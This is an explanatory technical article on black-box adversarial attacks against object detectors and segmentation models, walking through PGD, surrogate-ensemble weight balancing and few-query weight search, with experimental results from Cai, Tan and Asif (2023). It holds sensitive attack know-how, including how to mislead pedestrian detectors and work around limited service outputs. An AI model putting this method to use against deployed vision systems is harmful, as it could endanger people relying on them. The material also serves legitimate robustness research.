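# Surrogate ensembles and few-query attacks on black-box object detectors and segmentation models

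## Object detectors, segmentation models and black-box attacks

A surrogate-ensemble attack aims to make an image-recognition model (the victim) give wrong answers when the attacker cannot look inside it. The attacker computes a faint change to an image that misleads an ensemble of other models that do the same job (the surrogates). The attacker then sends the changed image to the victim in the hope that it fails too. In the few-query version, the attacker uses a few of the victim's answers to adjust how much weight each surrogate gets. Most research on these attacks concerns image classifiers, which give one label to a whole image. The main experiments on object detectors and segmentation models appeared between 2021 and 2023.

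### What the models output

An object detector locates the objects in an image and assigns each one a category. Its output is a list with one entry per object, so the length varies from image to image. Cai, Tan and Asif (2023), in *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction*, write this list as a table with six columns: the category, four numbers that define a rectangular bounding box, and a confidence score. A semantic segmentation model assigns a category to every pixel, so it returns 524,288 labels for a street photograph of 512 by 1024 pixels. Researchers call both tasks dense prediction.

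Detectors fall roughly into four families, which *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection* (Cai, Xie and colleagues, 2022) uses to group its test models. A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN first runs a region proposal network, which marks areas likely to hold an object, and then classifies each area and refines its box. A one-stage detector such as YOLOv3 predicts categories and boxes in a single pass, which is faster but, according to *DETOUR* (2026), somewhat less accurate. Many detectors use preset rectangles called anchor boxes as reference points. Anchor-free detectors such as FoveaBox do not, which simplifies the pipeline and helps with objects of unusual size or shape (*Designing Object Detection Models for TinyML*, 2025). Most of these designs detect the same object several times and need a clean-up step, non-maximum suppression, to delete the duplicates. DETR,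 a transformer-based detector, predicts the whole set of objects at once and needs neither anchors nor non-maximum suppression (*Towards Unbiased Source-Free Object Detection via Vision Foundation Models*, 2026).

The boundaries between detector families are not fixed. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) counts Deformable DETR, a later variant of DETR, as a single-stage detector. Cai, Xie and colleagues list FreeAnchor as anchor-free, although the paper that introduced it has "Learning to Match Anchors" in its title. Whether an attack counts as transferring between families therefore depends partly on whose classification is used.

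The family name also leaves out a large part of the model. *MMDetection* (2019), the paper on the software library that supplied the detectors for both Cai papers, lists the backbone as a detector's first component. The backbone turns the image into feature maps (grids of numbers that encode which visual patterns occur where). A typical backbone is ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, without its last layer. A neck then refines the feature maps, and heads turn them into boxes and labels. Segmentation models also have backbones, which their names often include. For example, PSPNet-Res50 and PSPNet-Res101 use the same design with different backbones.

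*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) found that perturbations transfer between models with similar architectures regardless of task, though the damage varied considerably from model to model. This matters for tests on "unfamiliar" victims, because a held-out victim, whose architecture is not among the surrogates, can still share a backbone with them. In the main segmentation experiments of Cai, Tan and Asif, all the surrogates and two of the four victims used ResNet-50.

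### Perturbations and how an attacker computes them

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image's pixel values, computed by an attacker to make a model's output wrong while the image looks much the same to a person. The perturbation budget keeps the change faint by limiting how much any pixel value can change, on a scale of 0 to 255. With a budget of 8, a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Cai, Tan and Asif allowed 8 for segmentation models and 10, 20 or 30 for detectors. A larger budget makes an attack easier, so a success rate is hard to interpret without its budget.

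The standard procedure for finding the perturbation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Cai, Tan and Asif credit to Madry and colleagues (2018). It starts from a small or empty perturbation and repeats one update:

$$\delta^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(\delta^{t} - \lambda \, \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_{\delta}\, \mathcal{L}\left(f(x+\delta^{t}),\, y^{*}\right)\right)\right)$$

- $x$ is the original image.
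- $\delta^{t}$ is the perturbation after $t$ steps.
- $f$ is the model on which the attacker runs the computation.
- $y^{*}$ is the output the attacker wants, for instance the same list of objects with the person relabelled "car".
- $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, a number that shrinks as the model's output approaches $y^{*}$.
- $\nabla_{\delta}$ is the gradient, which gives for each pixel value the effect on the loss of raising that value slightly.
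- $\operatorname{sign}$ keeps only the direction of that effect, so that strong and weak gradients lead to steps of equal size.
- $\lambda$ is the size of the step.
- $\Pi_{\varepsilon}$ is the projection, which trims back any change that exceeds the budget $\varepsilon$.

If the attacker will accept any wrong output, the minus before $\lambda$ becomes a plus and the correct output $y$ replaces $y^{*}$. The update then moves away from the correct output instead of towards a chosen wrong one.

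### What the attacker can see

Computing the gradient in this formula requires the model's internal parameters. An attacker who has them has full, or white-box, access and can run PGD on the victim model itself. An attacker who can only query the model can send it images and read the output. An attacker with no access must prepare the whole attack without the victim model and gets no feedback from it.

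*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 59 attacks on image classifiers, counts any attack with less than white-box access as "black-box". It divides these into query-based attacks, which repeatedly query the victim model and adjust the image based on its outputs, and transfer attacks, which craft the image using only a surrogate model. A few-query hybrid attack begins as a transfer attack, then makes small corrections based on the victim's outputs. Conventional query-based attacks need hundreds or thousands of queries, whereas Cai, Tan and Asif used 5 to 20. The query count, Q, is the number of perturbed images the attacker tries on the victim in one attack, though papers differ on whether the first try counts.

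In most of these experiments, the victim is a black box only because the researchers choose not to look inside it. Cai, Tan and Asif took surrogates and victims from the same public libraries and did not use the victims' gradients. All their detectors were also trained on COCO, a set of photographs with 80 object categories. A company's detector trained on private data could differ from the surrogates more than any of these victims did.

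The information in each reply matters, as well as the number of replies. Zheng and colleagues distinguish score-based attacks, which read the victim's confidence scores, from decision-based attacks, which get only the final label. For example, if an attacker wants a person to be labelled "car" and a change to the image raises the victim's confidence in "car" from 0.05 to 0.20, the scores show progress even though the label is still "person".

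Cai, Xie and colleagues assumed that an attacker sees a detector's labels and box positions but not its scores, and used this feedback only to decide when to stop. Cai, Tan and Asif also compare values of the victim's loss to choose between settings of the surrogates' weights, and comparing two failed attempts requires feedback that varies by degree. Segmentation models give such feedback even when they return only labels, because they label every pixel and an attacker can count how many labels have changed.

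### Goals and scores

An attack can make a detector miss an object (a vanishing attack), add false boxes or change labels. A targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong output, such as detecting a person as a car, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong output.

The usual measure for targeted attacks on detectors is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked images on which the attack reaches its goal. Both Cai papers count an attack as successful only if the new label appears on the victim object with an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.3. IoU is the area that two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. For example, if a person is in a box 100 pixels square and the attack produces a "car" box of the same size shifted 50 pixels to one side, the IoU is 0.33 and the attack succeeds. With a shift of 60 pixels, the IoU is 0.25 and the attack fails.

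Both papers also use a target label absent from the original picture, so that a real car next to the person cannot be counted as a success. The score depends only on the victim object, and whether the other objects in the scene keep their labels does not affect it. By contrast, mean average precision (mAP), the standard accuracy measure for detectors, covers every object, and Cai, Tan and Asif use it to compare vanishing attacks.

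Untargeted attacks on segmentation models aim to lower the mean intersection over union (mIoU). The intersection over union (IoU) for a category is the number of pixels that both the model and the correct labels assign to it, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. The mIoU is the average over categories. Suppose an image has six road pixels and four car pixels, and the model labels two of the car pixels as road. The IoU is 6/8 for road and 2/4 for car, so the mIoU is 62.5%, although eight of the ten pixels are labelled correctly. On clean images from Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, the victim models in Cai, Tan and Asif had mIoUs of 77 to 79%.

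Targeted attacks on segmentation need a different measure, the pixel success ratio (PSR), which is the share of pixels in a chosen region that take the attacker's target label. If the region has 2,000 road pixels and the model labels 1,400 of them "building", the PSR is 70%. Cai, Tan and Asif made the task hard by attacking the largest category in the scene and targeting the label that the model considered least likely there.

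"ASR" (attack success rate) does not mean the same thing in every paper. *SegTrans* (2025), a paper on transfer attacks against segmentation models, reports an ASR that appears to be calculated from the victim model's mIoU with and without the perturbation, so an ASR of 40% there would describe lost accuracy, not 40 successful attacks in 100.

Scores differ even more between attack goals. An untargeted attack can change the output in whatever way is easiest, and on a detector with 80 categories any of the 79 wrong labels will do. A vanishing attack only has to keep the detector from reporting an object. A targeted attack has to raise one particular label to a reportable confidence, in the right place, on a model whose boundaries between categories may differ from the surrogate's. In Cai, Tan and Asif's experiments, with the same two surrogates, the same budget and no queries, the untargeted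 attack reduced the mIoU of PSPNet-Res101 from 78% to 8%, while the targeted attack changed only 12% of the pixels to the chosen label.

### One surrogate as the baseline

The simplest transfer attack runs PGD on a single surrogate and needs no queries. It sometimes works very well, so any ensemble has to beat it. Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), in *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks*, ran it on Cityscapes with the convolutional model FCN as the surrogate. The attack cut the mIoU of seven other convolutional models from 77–80% to 3–8%, while two transformer-based models, SegFormer and SETR, kept 34% and 42%. With SegFormer as the surrogate, the convolutional models kept 27–35% and SETR kept 43%, so SETR was not an easy victim for SegFormer even though both are transformer-based.

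Attacks transfer similarly unevenly between detectors. *AdvSerial* (2026) tested adversarial patches against pedestrian detectors. These patches are visible patterns in one part of the scene, so they are not subject to a small pixel budget. A patch made on YOLOv5 succeeded in 87% of cases on YOLOv2, but patches made on YOLO models reached only 4 to 30% on Faster R-CNN. Patches made on the transformer-based D-DETR reached about 74% on YOLO detectors, while patches made on YOLO detectors reached 16 to 62% on D-DETR. The paper attributes the drop between detector families to differences in detection heads and training objectives.

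More computation on the same surrogate helps little. In Liu and colleagues' tests on image classifiers, PGD's average success rate over ten victims was 8.24% with 10 gradient computations and 8.00% with 40. They attribute this to overfitting, in which the perturbation comes to exploit quirks of one model that other models lack. An ensemble is meant to counter this, because a perturbation that misleads several different models is less likely to depend on the quirks of any one.

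That idea is easy to apply to classifiers. Nearly all of them train with cross-entropy loss and produce loss values of similar size, so an attacker can simply add the losses up. But each detector has its own training loss. Faster R-CNN's loss has terms for the category, the box and the region proposals, while YOLO has no region proposals, so its loss lacks that term. Some earlier attacks, including DAG and RAP, target the region proposal network and so work only on two-stage detectors. Chow and colleagues' TOG method (2020) avoids this problem by using whatever training loss the detector has, and both Cai papers do the same.

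That makes the attack possible on any detector the attacker holds, but the losses of two detectors can differ by more than a factor of ten, and the larger one dominates a plain sum. The attacker therefore has to weight the losses, either so that each surrogate contributes equally (weight balancing) or according to the victim's outputs (weight search). This is less of a problem with segmentation models. The surrogates in Cai, Tan and Asif are all trained with cross-entropy, and their losses fall in a similar range.

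## How the surrogates' weights are set

### The weighted sum of losses

An attack on one surrogate uses PGD to lower that model's loss. An ensemble attack follows the same procedure with a weighted sum of losses in place of the single loss. Cai, Tan and Asif write the problem as

$$x^{*}(\alpha) = \arg\min_{x} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i \, \mathcal{L}_i\left(f_i(x),\, y^{*}\right)$$

- $N$ is the number of surrogates.
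- $f_i$ is one of the surrogates, and $\mathcal{L}_i$ is its own training loss.
- $\alpha_i$ is the weight that the attacker gives to that loss, and $\alpha$ without an index stands for the whole set of weights.
- $\arg\min$ picks the image that makes the sum smallest, among the images that stay within the perturbation budget.
- $x^{*}(\alpha)$ is the resulting image, which depends on the weights.

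The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so at each PGD step the attacker computes one gradient per surrogate, multiplies each by its weight, adds them up and keeps only the sign. Suppose the gradient for one pixel value is 0.20 on one surrogate and −0.05 on another. With weights of 1 and 1 the sum is 0.15, and PGD lowers the pixel value. With weights of 1 and 5 the sum is −0.05, and PGD raises it. The weights affect the step only at pixel values like this one, where the surrogates' gradients have opposite signs.

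Only the ratios between the weights matter, because multiplying every weight by ten changes none of the signs and so gives the attacker the same image. An ensemble of two surrogates therefore has one number to set, and an ensemble of five has four.

An attacker who targets classifiers can also average the surrogates' probabilities, or their logits (the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities), and compute one loss from the average. This works because classifiers trained for the same categories return one number per category in the same order. Detector outputs do not line up in this way. The third entry in Faster R-CNN's list may be a dog while the third in YOLOv3's is a car, and the lists may differ in length. The mismatch is worse before the clean-up step, because each detector scores its own set of candidate boxes. The attacker can still add the losses together, since a loss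 is a single number whatever the output looks like. Cai, Tan and Asif combine the losses of two detectors and two segmentation models in one sum to craft a perturbation that works on both tasks.

Adding losses also gives more weight to the surrogate that is not yet fooled than averaging probabilities does. Suppose one classifier gives the target label a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.01. The averaged probability is 0.50, which is a cross-entropy loss of 0.69. Averaging the two classifiers' losses gives 2.31, nearly all of it from the second classifier. A slight increase in that classifier's probability lowers the averaged loss 50 times as much as it lowers the loss of the averaged probability. This suits an attacker who wants to mislead every surrogate, not just most of them.

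### Why several surrogates should transfer better than one

The idea that an ensemble avoids the quirks of any one model comes from work on classifiers, where ensembles are now a standard approach. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) sorts more than a hundred transfer attacks into six classes, including ensemble attacks. The other five change the gradient computation, the input image, the loss function or the surrogate's internal computation, or train a separate network to produce the perturbation.

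A simplified calculation shows when the idea should hold. Take one pixel value and split each surrogate's gradient into a part that the victim's gradient shares and an error peculiar to that surrogate. Averaging over $N$ surrogates keeps the shared part and shrinks the error. If the errors all have variance $\sigma^2$ and each pair has correlation $\rho$, the variance of the averaged error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}\right)$$

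With five surrogates and unrelated errors ($\rho = 0$), the variance falls to 20% of its single-surrogate value. With a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 60%, and adding more surrogates cannot bring it below 50%. Five models of similar design therefore help much less than five different ones. In real attacks, PGD takes many steps and its errors build up from one step to the next, but diversity among the surrogates still matters.

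The evidence from classifiers fits this. *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2023) describes single-surrogate methods that transfer between convolutional networks but fail on vision transformers, and presents ensembles of diverse architectures as the remedy. In the segmentation experiments of Cai, Tan and Asif, attacks that succeeded on the victim had almost always succeeded on every surrogate, but success on the surrogates did not guarantee success on the victim. With two surrogates and 20 queries, the targeted attack gave the target label to 85 to 89% of the pixels on the surrogates but only 47 to 52% on victims with a ResNet-101 backbone. Misleading every surrogate therefore seems nearly necessary on segmentation models, but not sufficient. This relationship is weaker on detectors. With five surrogates, the attack succeeded more often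 on the victim FreeAnchor (77.6%) than on the surrogate FCOS (73.5%), so some images misled the victim without misleading every surrogate.

### Weight balancing

If one surrogate's loss is far larger than the rest, the other surrogates have little effect on the attack. Cai, Tan and Asif measured the losses of several detectors on 500 images from the Pascal VOC dataset and found that YOLOv3's loss for a targeted attack was nearly 60 times Faster R-CNN's. In an unweighted sum of the two losses, Faster R-CNN contributes about 1.6%.

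If the gradients are in the same proportion as the losses, the two surrogates have shares of 1/61 and 60/61. By the calculation above, these shares cut the variance of two unrelated errors by only 3%, whereas equal shares cut it by half. By that measure, the unbalanced pair is equivalent to 1.03 surrogates.

Weight balancing sets each surrogate's weight to the sum of all the losses, divided by $N$ times that surrogate's own loss:

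$$\alpha_i = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}_j\left(f_j(x),\, y^{*}\right)}{N \, \mathcal{L}_i\left(f_i(x),\, y^{*}\right)}$$

If two surrogates have losses of 1 and 60, the sum is 61 and $N$ is 2. The surrogate with a loss of 1 gets a weight of 61/2 = 30.5, and the surrogate with a loss of 60 gets 61/120, or about 0.51. Each then contributes 30.5 to the total, which is still 61. The formula uses only the surrogates' losses, so the attacker can set the weights without querying the victim. The weights depend on the image and the target output, since both affect the losses.

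An earlier attack by Cai, Xie and colleagues weighted Faster R-CNN four times as heavily as YOLOv3 for every image. This reduced the imbalance, but when YOLOv3's loss is 60 times as large, balancing requires a ratio of 60. At a ratio of four, YOLOv3 would still have supplied about 94% of the sum. In the 2023 paper's ablation, balancing alone nearly tripled the average success rate on unseen detectors at the smallest budget, which suggests that the difference between the two ratios matters.

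The formula equalizes the surrogates' losses, but PGD uses their gradients, which need not be proportional to the losses. Suppose that at some pixel value YOLOv3's gradient is 10 times Faster R-CNN's and its loss is 60 times as large. After balancing, Faster R-CNN's gradient is six times YOLOv3's, so the attacker has overcorrected. Adding a positive constant to a surrogate's loss would also reduce its weight, even though its gradient would not change.

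Balancing gives equal weight to equal percentage cuts in each model's loss. Cutting either loss by 10%, from 1 to 0.9 or from 60 to 54, lowers the weighted sum by 3.05. This is a reasonable way to compare models whose losses are on different scales, provided that a 10% cut means roughly the same thing for each.

An attacker could balance the gradients directly by dividing each surrogate's gradient by its own average size before adding them up. This would also need no queries, because the attacker can compute every surrogate's gradient. Momentum attacks on classifiers already divide the gradient by its size at each step to make successive steps comparable. Cai, Tan and Asif do not test this alternative, so their results support their balancing method over equal weights, but not over other ways of putting detectors on a common scale.

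The attacker computes the weights once, on the unperturbed image, so the surrogates' contributions become unequal when their losses fall at different speeds. If YOLOv3's loss drops from 60 to 6 while Faster R-CNN's drops from 1 to 0.5, their weighted losses go from 30.5 each to about 3 and 15. The paper on classifiers that proposes adaptive fusion addresses a related problem. It criticizes earlier ensembles for combining the surrogates' outputs evenly, and adjusts how much each surrogate counts.

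The other limit applies to untargeted attacks, in which the attacker raises the loss for the correct output. On a clean image that loss can be close to zero, and dividing by it gives a very large weight. If two surrogates have losses of 0.01 and 1, the first would get a weight of about 50. Targeted attacks rarely have this problem, since a model that classifies an object as a person has a substantial loss for the answer "car".

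### Weight search as two nested problems

Balanced weights are the same for every victim, even though a victim may resemble one surrogate more than the others. For example, Libra R-CNN is a two-stage detector like Faster R-CNN, so an attacker who knew the victim was Libra R-CNN might give Faster R-CNN more weight. A black-box attacker doesn't know the victim's architecture, so it uses the victim's outputs to set the weights.

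*Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (BASES), by Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), introduced the method. It treats the surrogates and the PGD procedure together as a "perturbation machine" that turns a set of weights into a perturbed image. The attacker searches for the weights whose image works best on the victim. Cai, Tan and Asif extended the method to detectors and segmentation models, and credit BASES for it in their conference slides. They added the step of starting from balanced weights, and treat weight search without balancing as equivalent to BASES.

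In symbols, the attacker looks for

$$\alpha^{*} = \arg\min_{\alpha} \; \mathcal{L}_v\left(f_v\left(x^{*}(\alpha)\right),\, y^{*}\right)$$

where $f_v$ is the victim and $\mathcal{L}_v$ is its loss. There are two problems here, one inside the other. The inner problem is to craft the image $x^{*}(\alpha)$ for given weights, which the attacker solves with PGD on the surrogates. The outer problem is to choose the weights. Each time the attacker changes a weight, the inner problem has to be solved again, because the attacker cannot tell how new weights will work without crafting a new image.

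Cai, Tan and Asif proceed as follows:

1. Set the weights with the balancing formula.
2. Craft an image with those weights and send it to the victim. Stop if the attack succeeds.
3. Otherwise, pick one weight and craft two new images, one with the weight raised by a step $\gamma$ and one with it lowered by $\gamma$.
4. Send both to the victim, stop if either succeeds, and otherwise keep the value of the weight that gave the smallest victim loss.
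5. Move to the next weight, and start again with the first after the last.

They give no value for $\gamma$, and the choice needs care after balancing. With weights of 30.5 and 0.51, a step of 0.5 barely changes the larger weight but either cuts the smaller one almost to zero or nearly doubles it. A step of 1 could make the smaller weight negative, and PGD would then push that surrogate away from the target output. Making the step a percentage of the weight avoids both problems.

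The table below follows five queries with steps of 20%, starting from the balanced weights in the example. The victim's losses are invented.

| Query | Weight of Faster R-CNN | Weight of YOLOv3 | Ratio | Victim's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.5 | 0.51 | 60 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 36.6 | 0.51 | 72 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 24.4 | 0.51 | 48 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 36.6 | 0.61 | 60 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 36.6 | 0.41 | 90 | 2.8 |

After query 3 the attacker keeps 36.6 for Faster R-CNN, because it gave the smallest loss, and turns to YOLOv3's weight. After query 5 the attacker keeps 0.41. Query 4 brings the ratio of the weights back to 60. Only the ratio matters, so if PGD starts again from the clean photograph, it produces the same image as in query 1 and the query is wasted. With two surrogates, raising one weight has the same effect as lowering the other, so the attacker is searching over one number, the ratio. An attacker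 who adjusted the ratio directly could have used query 4 to try a new value.

Solving the inner problem takes computing time but no queries. On one RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, Cai, Tan and Asif needed an average of 0.5 seconds per query to attack a detector with two surrogates and 1 second with five. Attacks on segmentation models, which used larger images, took 2.5 and 5.5 seconds per query. Twenty queries with five segmentation surrogates therefore take nearly two minutes per photograph, which is slow for video but practical for a single image.

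A better inner attack might reduce the number of queries needed. Wang and colleagues compared attacks using one ResNet-50 surrogate. The basic iterative attack, which takes the same kind of step as PGD, had an average success rate of 27.7% over 13 models and defences, including the surrogate itself. Adding momentum, so that each step also follows the direction of earlier steps, raised this to 38.3%. These were untargeted attacks on classifiers, so the gain may differ for detectors, but an attacker could add momentum to the inner problem without changing the rest of the search.

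### Counting the queries

When the search tries both directions for each weight, it needs one query for the first image and two for each weight it adjusts. One pass through the weights of a two-surrogate ensemble therefore takes five queries. With five surrogates, one pass takes 11, but Cai, Tan and Asif allow at most 10 on any detector. In their test of ensemble size the limit was 5, so the search could adjust at most two of the five weights, and the other three kept their balanced values. For segmentation they allowed 20 queries, which is enough for one pass with six surrogates, since that takes 13.

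These are upper limits, because the attacker stops at the first success. In a variant that uses fewer queries, the attacker raises the weight first and lowers it only if raising it did not help. This takes one query instead of two when raising the weight helps, but the attacker then misses cases where lowering it would have helped more.

Cai, Tan and Asif count the first attempt as query 1, but their segmentation results label an attack that uses balanced weights without any search as Q = 0. If these labels are taken strictly, an attack listed at Q = 20 could involve 21 images. The extra image makes little difference at 20 queries but adds a fifth to a limit of 5.

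For attacks on detectors, neither count includes the query in which the researchers ran the victim on the clean image to pick the object to attack. An attacker without direct access to the victim would have to send the clean image first, or guess from a surrogate's output which objects the victim detects. Guessing would usually work for a large, clear object. For segmentation, an illustration in the 2023 paper takes the region to attack from the output of FCN, one of the surrogates, so it doesn't need this query.

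### Few weights instead of many pixels

Attackers search over weights because there are so few of them. A colour photograph of 375 by 500 pixels has 562,500 pixel values. An attacker who adjusts these directly learns little from each query, because it tests only one of an enormous number of possible combinations of changes. BASES searches over one weight per surrogate and gives this as the reason it needs few queries. Its search against a classifier used up to 20 surrogates, and so at most 20 weights.

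Searching over weights instead of pixels rules out most of the possible images. With two surrogates, the attacker can reach only the images produced by varying a single weight ratio. If none of them misleads the victim, further queries cannot help, whereas a search over pixels could in principle continue until it succeeded. Weight search therefore relies on some mix of the surrogates' gradients being close to the victim's.

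How much searching over the weights can help depends on how different the surrogates are. If the attacker held two identical copies of Faster R-CNN, the search would waste its queries, because the weighted sum of two identical gradients always has the same sign and every choice of weights would give the same image. Two detectors with different heads but the same backbone fall between that case and a varied ensemble. The weights must be able to steer the image towards models unlike either surrogate, and the number of surrogates alone does not determine whether they can.

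Cai, Tan and Asif acknowledge that the attack needs a diverse set of surrogates, which may not be available, and that it takes more memory and computation than an attack on one model. In *T-SEA*, a paper on transfer attacks against detectors, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) use a single model because they consider ensembles resource-intensive and different models for one task hard to obtain. The objection is weak for the 80 everyday categories in COCO, since public libraries offer many pretrained detectors. It is stronger for a specialized task, such as finding faults in a particular product, where the attacker might have to train every surrogate from scratch on data that the victim's owner has kept private.

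### What the victim has to return

Between two images, the attacker keeps the one with the smaller loss on the victim model. A classifier's cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability of the target label, so the attacker can compute it if the service returns its probabilities. The BASES code has scripts for classifiers and for Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-recognition service.

With detectors, however, an attacker who receives only the final boxes, labels and scores cannot reconstruct the training loss. Part of Faster R-CNN's loss depends on the region proposals, which the model uses internally and does not return. One-stage detectors compute their losses over thousands of candidate positions and discard nearly all of them before returning their output.

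Cai, Tan and Asif use each model's training loss when they attack surrogates, but they do not separately define the victim's loss. This did not matter in their experiments, where they had access to any internal value of the victim. Yahn (2025), in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, interprets the method as requiring access to the victim's loss function, and so groups it with attacks that use the victim model rather than with pure transfer attacks. If Yahn is right, the published detector results assume an attacker with more information than an ordinary customer of a detection service has.

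The attacker could replace the loss with a substitute, such as the highest score that the victim gives to the target label in a box that overlaps the attacked object. But services often leave out boxes with low scores, so a person relabelled "car" with a confidence of 0.05 would look the same as a person with no "car" score, and most failed attempts would tie. The score of the original label would help to break the ties. If the victim's confidence in "person" falls from 0.91 with one set of weights to 0.62 with another, the second set is probably better. The 2023 paper does not report how much of the search's benefit would remain with such a substitute.

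A service that returns boxes and labels without scores gives the attacker even less information. Its responses to failed attempts usually look alike, so the attacker can only try one set of weights after another until something works. This can still raise the success rate, because five different images have more chances than one. Cai, Xie and colleagues did something similar with their fixed list of attack plans. If their attack and weight search are compared at five queries each, both therefore get the same number of answers, but weight search gets more information from each one. Running weight search with a fixed list of weightings, ignoring the victim's loss, would show how much of its gain comes from the extra attempts alone.

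On segmentation models the assumption is easier to meet, because the pixel labels alone are enough to compare two failed attempts. For a targeted attack, the attacker can keep the weights that give the target label to the most pixels in the chosen region. For an untargeted attack, the attacker can keep the weights that change the most pixel labels compared with the clean image.

The released code uses more than the label map. Its setup instructions include replacing a function in the segmentation library so that it returns, for each pixel, the second most likely and least likely categories along with the predicted one. The code uses the least likely category to choose a difficult target label. An ordinary segmentation service would not return this category, but the attacker could get it from a surrogate or choose a target by hand. For segmentation, then, the extra information affects which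 target the attacker picks, but the weight search can run on the victim's ordinary output.

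## Experiments on object detectors

Weight balancing uses no queries, and weight search uses a few. Cai, Tan and Asif tested them separately and together to measure how much each adds to the success rate on the hard task of making a detector give one object in an image a chosen wrong label.

### The test

The researchers took 500 images from the VOC 2007 test set and 500 from the COCO 2017 validation set, all with two to six objects. For each image, they picked at random one of the objects the victim had detected. The results therefore describe moderately busy scenes, not images with a single object or a crowd.

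The basic ensemble was Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3. The five victims were RetinaNet (a one-stage detector that uses anchor boxes), Libra R-CNN, FoveaBox, FreeAnchor and DETR. All of these models had learned COCO's 80 categories, but VOC images use only 20 of them, so the researchers ignored detections in the other 60. They tried perturbation budgets of 10, 20 and 30 and allowed at most five queries per attack, the same as the number of attack plans in the earlier method of Cai, Xie and colleagues.

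Cai, Tan and Asif give no error bars. With 500 images, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so a difference of two or three points on a single victim model could be chance.

### Balancing and search, separately and together

They ran the attack in four versions, with balancing on or off and search on or off. When both were off, each surrogate's loss had a weight of 1. The table gives the simple mean of the attack success rates (in percent) over the five victims. They report the rate for each victim but not these means.

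| Version of the attack | VOC, budget 10 | VOC, budget 20 | VOC, budget 30 | COCO, budget 10 | COCO, budget 20 | COCO, budget 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, no search | 9.8 | 17.1 | 19.1 | 4.6 | 9.2 | 10.5 |
| Search only | 24.2 | 38.7 | 48.0 | 15.0 | 24.6 | 31.0 |
| Balancing only | 27.9 | 43.0 | 48.0 | 16.0 | 26.5 | 31.4 |
| Balancing and search | 48.7 | 67.3 | 76.1 | 30.6 | 49.7 | 57.6 |

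The version with both balancing and search beat the other three in all 30 combinations of victim, budget and dataset, so sampling error cannot explain the result. Balancing alone and search alone were close, with balancing usually slightly ahead. The exception was DETR, the victim with the lowest rates, where search alone did better in five of the six settings.

Balancing raised the success rate on VOC at budget 10 from 24% to 49% even with search on, so search did not find good weights from every starting point. One likely reason is that an attacker who starts from equal weights has only five queries to correct the large gap between the two surrogates' losses.

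On VOC, adding a five-query search to the balanced attack raised its success rate about as much as tripling the perturbation budget. The balanced attack reached 49% with search at budget 10 and 48% without search at budget 30. A larger budget did not make up for equal weights, with which the attack succeeded on 19% of images at budget 30, compared with 28% for balancing alone at budget 10.

Balancing helps because it makes the attack much more successful on one surrogate and only slightly less successful on the other. With equal weights on VOC at budget 10, the attack misled YOLOv3 on 91.5% of images and Faster R-CNN on only 27.9%. With balancing, the rates were 85.7% for YOLOv3 and 71.1% for Faster R-CNN.

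Since 71.1% of the images misled Faster R-CNN and 85.7% misled YOLOv3, at least 56.8% must have misled both. The average victim gave the target label on only 27.9%. Even if all of those successes came from images that misled both surrogates, at least half of the images that misled both failed on the victim. Two surrogates evidently cover only a small part of the variation in how detectors work.

### Lower rates on COCO

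The same attack was much less successful on COCO images. With balancing and search, the average success rate at budget 10 was 31%, against 49% on VOC. At budget 30 it was 58% against 76%, a smaller gap in relative terms.

Part of the drop occurs before the attack reaches the victim. In the supplement by Cai, Tan and Asif, the balanced attack without search misled Faster R-CNN on 57% of COCO pictures and YOLOv3 on 65%, compared with 71% and 86% on VOC. The attacker has full access to both models, so the task itself must be harder on COCO. This may be partly because the target can be any of 80 categories on COCO, including rare ones, but only one of 20 common categories on the filtered VOC pictures. COCO scenes also tend to contain smaller objects. Cai, Tan and Asif do not test either explanation.

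In relative terms, balancing and search helped at least as much on COCO as on VOC. At a budget of 10, together they multiplied the average success rate by 6.6 on COCO and 5.0 on VOC. The reported gain of more than fourfold over the baseline roughly fits these averages. But that baseline is the surrogate pair with equal weights, and an attacker with one good surrogate could do better.

### The gain over one surrogate

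Cai, Tan and Asif also varied the ensemble size from one to five on VOC, with a budget of 10 and at most five queries. The table shows the success rate in percent on each victim, with the mean added.

| Ensemble size | Model added | RetinaNet | Libra R-CNN | FoveaBox | FreeAnchor | DETR | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Faster R-CNN | 31.3 | 31.2 | 29.8 | 40.4 | 10.6 | 28.7 |
| 2 | YOLOv3 | 53.2 | 56.6 | 47.2 | 57.4 | 29.0 | 48.7 |
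| 3 | FCOS | 63.1 | 62.0 | 57.3 | 66.6 | 38.0 | 57.4 |
| 4 | Grid R-CNN | 68.7 | 71.0 | 67.6 | 74.4 | 49.6 | 66.3 |
| 5 | SSD | 68.9 | 70.2 | 68.4 | 77.6 | 53.2 | 67.7 |

Attacks with five surrogates and five queries succeeded on 68% of images, about 2.4 times the rate for Faster R-CNN alone. Attacks with two surrogates and five queries succeeded 1.7 times as often as Faster R-CNN alone. These ratios measure the method's benefit better than the fourfold gain does, because an attacker who has Faster R-CNN can always use it alone.

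Together, the two experiments separate the effect of the second surrogate from the effect of the queries. Faster R-CNN alone had an average success rate of 28.7%. Adding YOLOv3 with equal weights cut this by two thirds, to 9.8%. The balanced pair without queries averaged 27.9%, no better than Faster R-CNN alone. The pair did better only when the attacker used queries, averaging 48.7%.

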